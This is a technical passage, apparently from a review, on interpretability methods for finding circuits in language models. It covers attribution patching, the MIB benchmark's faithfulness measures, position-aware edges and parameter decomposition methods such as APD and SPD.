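The earlier example of doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights that follow extends to whole vectors. Multiply an activation by any invertible matrix T, and multiply the next weight matrix by T⁻¹ to compensate. The network computes the same function, but the change in activation becomes Tδ and the gradient becomes (T⁻¹)ᵀg. Their product stays the same:

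((T⁻¹)ᵀg) · (Tδ) = gᵀT⁻¹Tδ = g · δ

One matrix produces an attention head's values, and another converts their weighted sum into the head's output. Multiplying the values by a nonzero constant and dividing the second matrix by the same constant leaves the head's output unchanged. The choice of constant could give the gradient of the values any nonzero length, and so move the head to almost any place in a ranking by gradient norm without changing its attribution score.

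Rotating a gradient can change its L₁ and L∞ norms but not its L₂ norm. For example, rotating (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0). The L₂ norm stays at 1.41, but the L₁ norm falls from 2 to 1.41 and the L∞ norm rises from 1 to 1.41. A ranking by the L₁ or L∞ norm is therefore meaningful only if the individual entries of the gradient are meaningful.

A fixed unit of measurement removes the problem of scale. Marks and colleagues give every feature direction a length of 1, so the gradient with respect to a feature's activation is always the metric's slope per unit of distance in that direction. Another option is to multiply each neuron's gradient by the standard deviation of its activation over the dataset. Doubling the neuron's output doubles the standard deviation and halves the gradient, so the product does not change.

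The metric's scale can also vary between inputs, so inputs on which the model is very confident can dominate the average. Dividing each score by the difference in the metric between the clean and corrupted versions of the input corrects for this by expressing the score as a share of the behaviour. Suppose this difference is 10 for the first input in the opening example and 1 for each of the other three. After the division, C's signed mean falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while B's falls only from 0.3 to 0.23, so B overtakes C.

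### Comparing a neuron with a whole layer

The attribution score of a vector is a sum of one product per entry, so wider components tend to rank higher. The typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the width if the products have random signs, and in proportion to the width if they all have the same sign. The L₁ and L₂ norms also favor wider vectors. When all entries have the same size, a vector with 768 entries has 12 times the L₁ norm and 3.5 times the L₂ norm of a vector with 64 entries, while the L∞ norms are equal.

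Kramár and colleagues rank neurons separately from attention components because they expect the two groups to have effects of different sizes. Marks and colleagues had to compare components of different widths, and they acknowledge that comparing their error terms with neurons is unfair.

Another approach is to count wide components as larger. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), *MIB* measures a circuit's size by its edges, and one entry of a component's output vector counts as a fraction of the component's outgoing edges, which is 1/768 in a model of width 768. Suppose a whole head scores 2 and a single entry of a similar head's output scores 0.05. The head's score is 40 times as large, so the head is the better choice for a short list of components. But the head scores only 0.0026 per entry, about 1/19 of the single entry's score, so the single entry is the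 better choice for a circuit with a limited number of edges.

### Testing signed against absolute rankings

*MIB* uses each kind of ranking for a different purpose. It builds circuits of many sizes and plots their faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends CPR for finding the components that make a model good at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task, including the parts that hurt performance.

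*MIB* therefore selects edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Each ranking is tested on only one of the two measures, so the published results do not show which ranking is better on either.

Absolute ranking does not always win even on CMD. The table shows two sets of four edges. In both, the effects simply add up, and the total for the full model is 6:

| Edge scores | Ranking | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3 and 4 edges | Average distance from 1 |
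|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −3.5, +3, +2.5 | Signed | 0.67, 1.17, 1.58, 1 | 0.27 |
| +4, −3.5, +3, +2.5 | Absolute | 0.67, 0.08, 0.58, 1 | 0.42 |
| +6, −3, +2, +1 | Signed | 1, 1.33, 1.5, 1 | 0.21 |
| +6, −3, +2, +1 | Absolute | 1, 0.5, 0.83, 1 | 0.17 |

In the first set, absolute ranking adds a strong negative edge before there are enough positive edges to balance it. In the second set, the negative edge keeps the circuit from overshooting the full model for long.

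*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies a strong negative component will include it early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the method's CMD. The paper therefore puts its CMD results in an appendix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead reports CMD for RelP on Llama-3.1, where RelP came first on three tasks and second on the other two. Both papers test a modified backward pass on the same benchmark, but their main results concern different rankings.

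The closest thing to a direct test comes from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They started from EAP-IG scores and reserved a share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, then filled the remaining places by absolute score. They chose the share separately for each model and task. The table gives the CMD on the validation data, where lower is better:

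| Model and task | Absolute ranking | With places reserved for positive edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0411 | 0.0221 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.0254 | 0.0217 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.0564 | 0.0606 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.1403 | 0.1484 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.1234 | 0.1058 |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science questions | 0.0417 | 0.0548 |

Reserving places for edges with positive scores helped in three cases and hurt in three. The improvement on GPT-2 small was 46%, but Nikankin and colleagues chose the shares on the same validation data, which favours their method. The losses are hard to explain. The smallest share they tried was 30%, and if at least 30% of the top edges by absolute score were already positive, reserving that many places should not have changed the selection. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the program builds a connected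 circuit.

The metric can also remove the information that a signed ranking needs. *Beyond Patching* points out that KL divergence does not distinguish a move towards the right answer from a move away from it. With this metric, EAP-IG can leave out important components that work against the right answer.

The sign of an edge's score can also change with the data sample. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten resampled versions of the dataset. Excluding edges whose average score was practically zero, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions had positive scores in some versions and negative scores in others. Removing edges without a consistent sign improved CPR in all six cases on the validation data but worsened CMD in four of them. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.0254 to 0.2849.

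Their consistency test is also looser than it appears. They compute a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the resampled averages, but divide this spread by the square root of the number of resamples. The spread already estimates the standard error, so with ten resamples the interval is about a third of the proper width and corresponds to roughly 46% confidence. A stricter filter would remove more edges, including any like A, whose average is close to zero although it affects every input.

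## Choosing a circuit from the scores and testing it

To turn a ranking of edges into a circuit, a researcher must decide how many edges to keep and whether they have to form a connected graph. The researcher must then test the circuit as a whole, because edges that score well individually may not reproduce the behaviour together.

### From a ranking to a graph

The simplest rule keeps every edge whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is in the units of the metric, so multiplying the metric by ten changes the size of the circuit but not the ranking of the edges. Keeping the top n edges avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose n. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* sorts the edges by score and uses a binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a target value of the metric.

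A binary search is reliable only if adding edges never lowers performance. In an earlier example, adding four edges one at a time, in order of absolute score, gave a faithfulness of 0.67, 0.08, 0.58 and 1. If the target is 0.6, the search tries two edges, then three, fails both times and returns all four, although one edge would have been enough.

The top edges may also fail to connect the input to the output. Suppose that head A receives its information from the embeddings through one edge with a score of 5, and passes it on through five edges with a score of 1 each. A threshold of 2 keeps the incoming edge and drops all the outgoing ones, so the head can no longer affect the output. Greedy search, as *MIB* describes it, prevents this by building the circuit backwards:

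1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. Among all unused edges that lead into a node of the circuit, add the one with the highest score.
3. Add the node at the other end of that edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges.

Every node in the circuit then has a path to the output, but some nodes may have no path from the input. Haklay and colleagues use absolute scores in step 2 and remove those nodes afterwards.

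Suppose one of head A's outgoing edges leads to the logits. Head B also has an edge to the logits, with a score of 4, but receives its input through eight edges that score only 0.5 each. With n = 3, greedy search adds B's edge to the logits (4), then A's edge to the logits (1), then the edge from the embeddings to A (5). Nothing in the circuit leads into B, so the clean-up deletes B's edge and leaves a path from the embeddings through A to the logits. With n = 2, the search stops before it reaches the embeddings, and the clean-up deletes everything. Greedy search misses the working two-edge circuit through A because it picks each edge by that edge's score alone. Nikankin and colleagues instead choose all the edges at once with integer linear programming.

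Removing dead ends makes a circuit smaller without changing its output, as long as every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. If all of B's inputs are corrupted, B computes its corrupted output, so its edge to the logits carries the same activation whether or not that edge is in the circuit.

Connectivity seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests. *MIB* took the top n edges for almost every method and found that only information flow routes needed greedy search to perform well. That method scales each node's incoming scores separately, so the scores of edges into different nodes are not comparable.

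### One circuit per task or one per input

Most of these methods average the scores over many inputs and build one circuit for the task. Averaging can select a component that isn't the most important one on any input. Suppose head X scores 4 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, head Y does the reverse, and head Z scores 2.5 on every input. The averages are 2, 2 and 2.5, so a one-head circuit for the task contains Z, while a one-head circuit for any single input contains X or Y.

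Li and Subramani start from single inputs. They take the top 10% of components on each input as its circuit, then define the task circuit as the components that appear in at least a given share of the input circuits. In the example, a share of 50% gives a task circuit of X and Y, and a share of 51% gives an empty one. They measure how consistent the input circuits are with this formula:

reuse = average over inputs of (components that the input circuit shares with the task circuit) / (components in the input circuit)

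A component counted as reused if it appeared in at least 50% of the input circuits. Across six tasks and five models, median reuse for attention heads and MLP blocks was 88.6% with EAP-IG scores and 78.4% with RelP scores. For individual neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%. The reuse of heads and MLP blocks is far above chance, because if the input circuits were random, each component would appear in about a tenth of them and almost none would reach 50%.

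The measured reuse of heads and MLP blocks depends on the share of inputs whose circuits must include a component for it to count as reused. When the required share was 100%, mean reuse under EAP-IG fell to 38.5%. Neuron reuse was already close to zero at 85%. A neuron circuit for a whole task therefore leaves out nearly all the neurons that rank highly on any one input.

Li and Subramani also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through pretraining. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards, so longer training does not necessarily make circuits more uniform across inputs.

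### Giving each position its own edges

A circuit that doesn't distinguish token positions must include each edge at every position or at none, even if the edge matters at only one. Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), chooses edges separately at each position. For edges between components at the same position, it uses the ordinary edge score without summing over positions.

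Attention also moves information between positions, and the ordinary graph has no separate edges for this. PEAP adds three edges for each pair of a current position and an earlier or identical one: one for the earlier position's key, one for its value, and one for the current position's query where it meets that key. It scores each of them as follows:

1. Replace only that key, value or query with its corrupted version and keep everything else in the head clean.
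2. Recompute the head's attention weights and its output at the current position.
3. Subtract the head's clean output, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient of the metric with respect to that output.

Step 2 recomputes the softmax exactly, so a saturated head does not cause the false negatives that Kramár and colleagues found. The linear approximation applies only to the computation after the head.

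Separating positions makes the graph much larger. In GPT-2 small, the number of edges rises from 32,491 to an average of about 593,000 on IOI sentences. In Llama-3-8B the average is 25.7 million.

### Aligning sentences of different lengths

Averaging position-specific scores over a dataset is simple if every sentence has the same template and length. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divide each sentence into spans by role and call the ordered list of roles a schema. They select the circuit on a simplified graph with one position per span. To test it on a sentence, they replace each selected edge with all the matching edges between that sentence's tokens. The circuit's size therefore varies with the length of the spans, and they report the average size.

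Every sentence must contain the same spans in the same order. Even IOI sentences don't meet this requirement, because the indirect object comes before the subject in some and after it in others. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the data into two sets with separate schemas, since a single span covering both names would mix their signals.

They also automated the process with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model proposes a schema for each of three groups of five sentences, merges the proposals and labels the sentences with the merged schema. If it validly labels fewer than 80% of the sentences, the process starts again. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the researchers' standards for labelling.

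A language model may divide a sentence in a way that doesn't match how the network under study processes it. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried marking the tokens whose product of embedding and gradient was largest before asking the language model for a schema. On Greater-Than, the schema made without these marks put all four digits of the starting year in one span. The schema made with them separated the last two digits, which determine the valid answers, as the human-written schema did.

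The main test was how often a circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. On Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B, position-specific circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than pooled ones. On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this gain comes from the way edges are counted, since one pooled edge in a 16-token sentence counts as 16 position-specific edges. Circuits from automatic schemas with marked tokens were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, and sometimes more faithful.

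### Measuring faithfulness at many sizes

*MIB* defines faithfulness for a metric m, the logit difference, as:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

In the empty circuit, every component has its corrupted activation. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −1 in the empty circuit and 3 in the circuit under test, the faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Haklay and colleagues leave the empty circuit out of their formula, which would give 3/4 = 0.75.

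*MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It joins these points with straight lines to compute CPR, the area under the curve, and CMD, the area between the curve and 1. This avoids choosing a single threshold, but large circuits get most of the weight because the interval from 50% to 100% is half of the total width, while the interval from 0.1% to 1% is less than a hundredth of it.

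If a method's circuits have zero faithfulness at every size up to 1% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 2% upwards, its CMD is 0.014, which would look almost perfect in a table. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the edges is about 325 edges, so CMD barely reflects whether a method can find a circuit small enough for a person to study edge by edge.

At the other end of the scale, random circuits in GPT-2 small have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 on IOI. A method would get these scores if its circuits had zero faithfulness at every size below 100%, so even a random half of the edges seems to preserve almost none of the behaviour.

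### Gradient scores against learned masks

*MIB* covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. It includes only the 11 combinations of model and task in which the model is accurate enough for its circuit to be worth studying.

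The main alternative to gradient scores is uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over all the edges to preserve the model's output while keeping few of them. It uses so much memory that *MIB* could run it on only three of the 11 combinations. The table shows these three, with CMD (lower is better) before CPR (higher is better):

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Planted circuit, area under the curve |
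|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.30 |
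| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | 0.74 |

The learned mask matches the gradient methods on IOI but has a much higher CMD on multiple-choice questions. Its CPR stays near 1 on IOI because it is trained to reproduce the full model. EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 means its circuits, averaged over sizes, favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does.

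*MIB* concludes that EAP-IG with blended inputs performs best on average on both measures. On CPR, it beats plain edge attribution patching in all 11 combinations. On CMD, it does better in four, worse in three and the same in four, at the two decimal places that *MIB* reports. Its average CMD is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for the plain method, but without Qwen-2.5 on IOI the plain method has the lower average. Small differences on the multiple-choice task are also weak evidence, because its test set has only 50 questions.

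*MIB* found much better circuits when it computed scores with corrupted activations than with mean or optimal ablation. In GPT-2 small on IOI, edge attribution patching had a CMD (lower is better) of 0.03 with corrupted activations, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with the optimal constant. The benchmark also tests circuits with corrupted activations, which favors methods that use them to compute scores.

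Neurons did poorly partly because *MIB* counts each neuron as a fraction of all its component's outgoing edges, so a neuron circuit cannot reduce its size by dropping edges it doesn't need.

### Planted circuits and exact patching

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so *MIB* also includes a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, trained to solve IOI with a circuit its researchers specified in advance. The last column of the table shows how well each method ranks that circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest, at 0.81.

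Only this test penalises a method for missing a backup route, since a circuit can be faithful without one. But the result comes from one small model with a simplified circuit, and training a network to follow a design may produce a cleaner structure than ordinary training does.

Exact patching scored only 0.28 on the planted circuit. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done poorly because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples, and because it measures each edge separately while the test removes many edges together. Noise from a small sample would push the planted-circuit score towards 0.5, so having fewer examples doesn't fully explain the 0.28.

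These results make overlap with exact patching a doubtful test of a circuit, because a method that reproduced exact patching perfectly would also reproduce its poor circuits in Qwen-2.5. Overlap is still the right test of whether a score predicts the effect of patching one component, and Zhang and Wang report that their curvature correction improves the recovery of important heads on IOI and Greater-Than.

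### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used *MIB* for an open competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits.

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their parallel version averages the scores of edge attribution patching and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential version uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for training a mask, so that the slower method begins with a good guess. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores:

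| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI (CMD / CPR) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CMD / CPR) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD / CPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Parallel | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

The hybrid had the highest CPR on all three, but the team did not submit results for the larger models. Nikankin and colleagues, who changed how to select edges instead of how to score them, covered nine combinations. Their CMD was close to EAP-IG's on most of them, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

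The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths from the embeddings to the logits. Their method isolates the effect of one path, whereas patching an edge affects every path that uses it. On IOI, the circuits they found had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far below the 0.72 of random circuits.

Small margins over the baselines are uncertain because the baselines may have been scored on a different test set. The tables in *Findings* label all the results as coming from the private test set, but the baseline figures match those *MIB* gives for the public set. The two sets contain different examples, and on IOI the private set uses different names and objects.

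### Readout contributions in reward models

*reward-lens* reports a striking disagreement between attribution and patching, but it uses a different kind of attribution score. The last step of a reward model, which gives each answer a single score called the reward, is linear:

reward = w · h + b

Here h is the residual stream at the final position, w is a fixed vector of weights and b is a constant. Since h is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all attention and MLP layers, the reward is also a sum. Each layer's term in it is w · (its output), which we call the layer's readout contribution.

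The study compared readout contributions with patch effects in two 8-billion-parameter reward models, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for each. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Ranking layers by readout contribution did not predict patch effects in ArmoRM and was somewhat misleading in Skywork-Reward. The study suggests that redundant routes through the network may compensate for a patched layer.

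The negative correlation is a reason not to treat direct contributions as causes, but it does not test gradient-based scores, because a readout contribution leaves out most of what attribution patching estimates. If an early layer's output is perpendicular to w, its readout contribution is zero, even if later layers turn that output into a large change in reward. Attribution patching multiplies the change in the output by a gradient that includes these later effects. The patches in the study also replaced activations at every position, while the readout contribution covers only the final one.

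### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A faithful circuit may consist mostly of components that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested this by setting a task circuit's activations to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on 200 new examples. They compared the result with ablating a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, taken from outside the circuit:

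necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 70% without the random set and to 10% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.67. With the top 10% of components and a required share of 50%, circuits of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Boolean logic, reuse was high but necessity was low, so the same components recurred across inputs without being especially important for accuracy.

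They then ablated the circuits of the other tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average accuracy it loses when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated. For heads and MLP blocks, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. Removing the addition circuit, for example, would typically reduce accuracy on addition about as much as removing another task's circuit.

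The main reason is that the circuits share many MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, they made up about 4% of all components but up to 41% of a circuit. The few attention heads common to all the tasks in that model had general-purpose roles.

A small gap can also appear when both ablations damage the model so much that accuracy cannot fall any further. The test then cannot detect a difference between the two circuits, even if they have different functions. Zeroing whole MLP blocks makes this more likely, although Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

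Neuron circuits had the opposite strengths. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, and the circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks. But neuron reuse was low, so a task's circuit includes only a small part of the neurons that rank highly on each input. Preliminary results for learned features did not resolve this trade-off either. Someone who wants to edit or disable one ability therefore has to choose between components that many abilities share and neurons that cover only part of the process.

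### Looking for directions that survive rewording

Changing the prompts or a method's settings can also change which components the method finds. Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and colleagues that documents both effects. Nikankin and colleagues found similar instability when they resampled a dataset, with some EAP-IG edge scores changing sign between samples.

*Beyond Patching* proposes a method called spectral circuit analysis to make circuits more stable. It uses several rewordings of each prompt and no corrupted inputs:

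1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on every rewording, and average these gradients for each prompt. Whatever depends on the wording tends to cancel.
2. Group the weights by layer and by type, attention or MLP. Within each group, stack the average gradients of all the prompts into a matrix.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which these gradients are largest. Keep enough directions to account for 95% of their squared size.
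4. Measure the group's consistency by scaling each prompt's gradient to length 1, averaging the results and taking the length of the average. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, and 0 if two gradients point in opposite directions.
5. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of the retained directions, divided by its number of weights and multiplied by the group's consistency.

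The paper reports that this matches or outperforms edge attribution patching and its variants on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, all the heads in its top-ten selections belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Neither result directly measures stability under rewording.

The method still needs corrupted inputs to test its rankings. The test replaces the top components' activations with those from corrupted inputs and records how quickly the metric changes. A second weakness is that steps 3 to 5 discard the overall size of the gradients. Making every gradient in a group a thousand times smaller would not change the retained directions, the consistency or the scores. A layer with almost no influence on the loss can therefore rank as high as an influential one if its small gradients point in a consistent direction.

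## Finding weight components: from gradient attributions to learned importance

Rankings of heads or neurons are often not useful because heads and neurons are often not sensible parts to rank. One neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, and one computation can extend over several heads or layers. Li and Subramani ran into both problems. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks were almost interchangeable between tasks, while their circuits of neurons left out most of what each input used.

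Sparse autoencoders offer better parts, but they split up activations, which are the results of a network's computations. The weights determine those computations, so three methods published between January 2025 and April 2026 split the weights into pieces and estimate which pieces the network needs on each input. The first uses gradient attributions to make this estimate, and the other two train a separate network to make it.

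### Writing the weights as a sum

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes the list as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P has as many entries as θ, so it can include weights from any number of neurons, heads and layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. It might store this fact in many neurons across several layers, but they argue that a single direction in the space of all weights would hold it. Removing that direction should damage the outputs that depend on the fact and leave the others unchanged.

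Countless sums have the same total. APD looks for one in which each input needs as few components as possible and each component is simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that it can write to.)

Both requirements come from the idea that the best description of a network's behaviour is the shortest. The description lists the components each input uses, and naming one of C components takes log₂(C) bits, or 10 bits if C is 1,024. If two simple matrices always act together, treating them as one component saves 10 bits on every input that uses them. If they often act separately, merging them makes the description longer, because it then includes a matrix the input does not need.

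The approach assumes that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in its weights. Braun and colleagues point out that theoretical constructions of networks with more computations than neurons have this property, but whether real networks have it is an empirical question.

### A gradient attribution for a set of weights

To decide which components an input x uses, APD gives each one an attribution:

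A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) · Σ over outputs o of (Σ over weights w of (∂f_o/∂θ_w) · P_c,w)² ]

Here f_o is one of the network's d outputs, θ_w is a single weight, and P_c,w is component c's share of that weight. Removing the component changes each weight by −P_c,w, so the inner sum is, apart from its sign, a first-order estimate of the change in output o. An attribution score estimates the effect of changing an activation in the same way.

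The rest of the formula takes the root mean square of these estimates, which is their L₂ norm divided by √d. APD needs such a norm because it is designed to preserve the whole output, not one chosen metric. Squaring prevents a rise in one output from cancelling a fall in another. It also gives extra weight to large effects, as it does when averaging over inputs. With 100 outputs, for example, a component that changes one output by 10 gets the same score as a component that changes every output by 1.

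Calculating this step exactly takes more than the one forward pass and one backward pass that Braun and colleagues describe. The formula squares the estimate for each output separately, so it needs one backward pass per output, or an equivalent forward calculation per component. This is manageable for a toy model with 100 outputs, but a language model has tens of thousands of outputs at every position, one for each token in its vocabulary.

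### Training the components that score highest

The components start out arbitrary, and APD trains them by repeating these steps:

1. Compute the attribution of every component on every input in a batch.
2. Keep the largest attributions across the whole batch, k per input on average. With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, this leaves 2,621 places, and one input may take several of them or none.
3. For each input, add up its selected components and run the network with only those weights.
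4. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original network's output, while keeping their total close to the original weights and their ranks low.

In some experiments, step 4 also matches activations inside the network, because the selected components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

A bad attribution can do more harm here than in a ranking of existing heads. Step 4 trains a component to reproduce the output only on inputs where step 2 selected it. If saturation gives a necessary component a low attribution, training shifts its function to other components, and the error becomes part of the decomposition.

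The first version of APD penalised the attributions themselves instead of selecting the top k, using a term Σ|A_c(x)|^p with p no greater than 1. Braun and colleagues report that this version worked less well "for unknown reasons", but they did not explore it thoroughly. Part of the reason may be that its published formulas include no second run with only the high-scoring components, so nothing in them would correct a misleading attribution.

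### Three toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, which is possible because few inputs are active at once. Its weight matrix has one column per input, and the network uses each column only when the corresponding input is active, so each column should become a separate component.

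APD found these components. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component was 0.998, and 0.996 in a larger version that compresses 40 inputs into ten numbers. Ordinary matrix factorisations could not have found them all, because they find at most as many parts as the matrix has dimensions, two in the small version and ten in the large one. However, the components were too small, averaging 89% and 94% of the length of the true columns. APD also worked on the five-input version only when Braun and colleagues took the attributions from the model made of components instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

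The second model computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share them. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components, since some stop being active during training, and APD found one for each of the 100 functions. They then removed half of the components at random. The error rose sharply if the removed half included components for the active inputs, but otherwise the output changed only slightly. Some components also partly computed a second function, so removing them caused errors when that function's input was active.

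The third model does the same task with 25 neurons in each of two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, which a layer-by-layer method would have missed. However, more of the components combined two functions. APD worked least well on a fourth network, which the researchers had written by hand instead of training. Small changes in the settings ruined the decomposition, and the researchers describe the published example as cherry-picked.

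### Why the choice of k matters

In the 100-function models, each input is active with a probability of 1%, so k = 1 matches the average number of functions needed per example. But the total for a batch of 256 examples has a mean of 256 and a standard deviation of about 16, so about half of all batches need more components than k = 1 allows. As a result, APD merges two functions into one component.

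With k = 1.28, the batch has 327 places, and the number of active functions almost never exceeds that. APD uses the spare places to spread one function over several components. On examples with a single active input, the model was accurate with the components selected at k = 1.28, but made large errors on some functions when limited to one component. Lowering k to 1 reduced these errors and produced more merged components.

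In the two-layer model, limiting each component to rank one in each layer almost solved the problem. A rank-one matrix could not represent two of these functions in full, so k could be lowered to discourage splitting without causing merging.

### Why the successor dropped gradient attributions

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), from June 2025, gives three reasons for replacing APD. First, each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network. Second, APD works only for a narrow range of settings and requires a value of k that nobody would know for a real model. Third, gradient attributions are often poor estimates of causal importance, as Syed and colleagues had found when they compared edge scores with exact patching.

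Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the memory by splitting each weight matrix W separately into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

The vector V determines which direction in the incoming activation a subcomponent responds to, and U determines the direction of its output. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while one subcomponent needs only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

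In place of an attribution, SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance value g on each input, from 0 (freely ablatable) to 1 (not ablatable). The small network receives a single number, the product of V and the incoming activation. The prediction then limits how far SPD may ablate the subcomponent, through a mask m that multiplies it:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the subcomponent can be anywhere between absent and fully present. If g is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.8.

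Each training step works as follows:

1. Predict g for every subcomponent on the current input.
2. Draw a separate r for each subcomponent and compute its mask.
3. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, add them up to form new weight matrices, and run the network.
4. Update the subcomponents and the predictors to bring the output closer to the original, with a penalty that pushes every g towards 0.

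Without the penalty, the predictors could set every g to 1 and match the output perfectly. A second loss masks one layer at a time, because masking all layers at once makes the training signal noisy. One random draw per step was enough.

A simple case shows how the predictor learns. Suppose that removing one subcomponent would change the output by e, and that partial removal has a proportional effect. The error is then e(1 − m), which equals e(1 − g)(1 − r). Squaring it and averaging over r gives:

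average squared error = e²(1 − g)²/3

If e is zero, the error is zero for any g, so the penalty brings g down to 0. If e is large, only a g close to 1 keeps the error small. Backpropagation still supplies the gradients that train the predictor, but the evidence about importance comes from actual ablations of many sizes. A saturated softmax may hide the effect of a tiny change in the weights, while a mask close to 0 produces the full change and exposes its effect.

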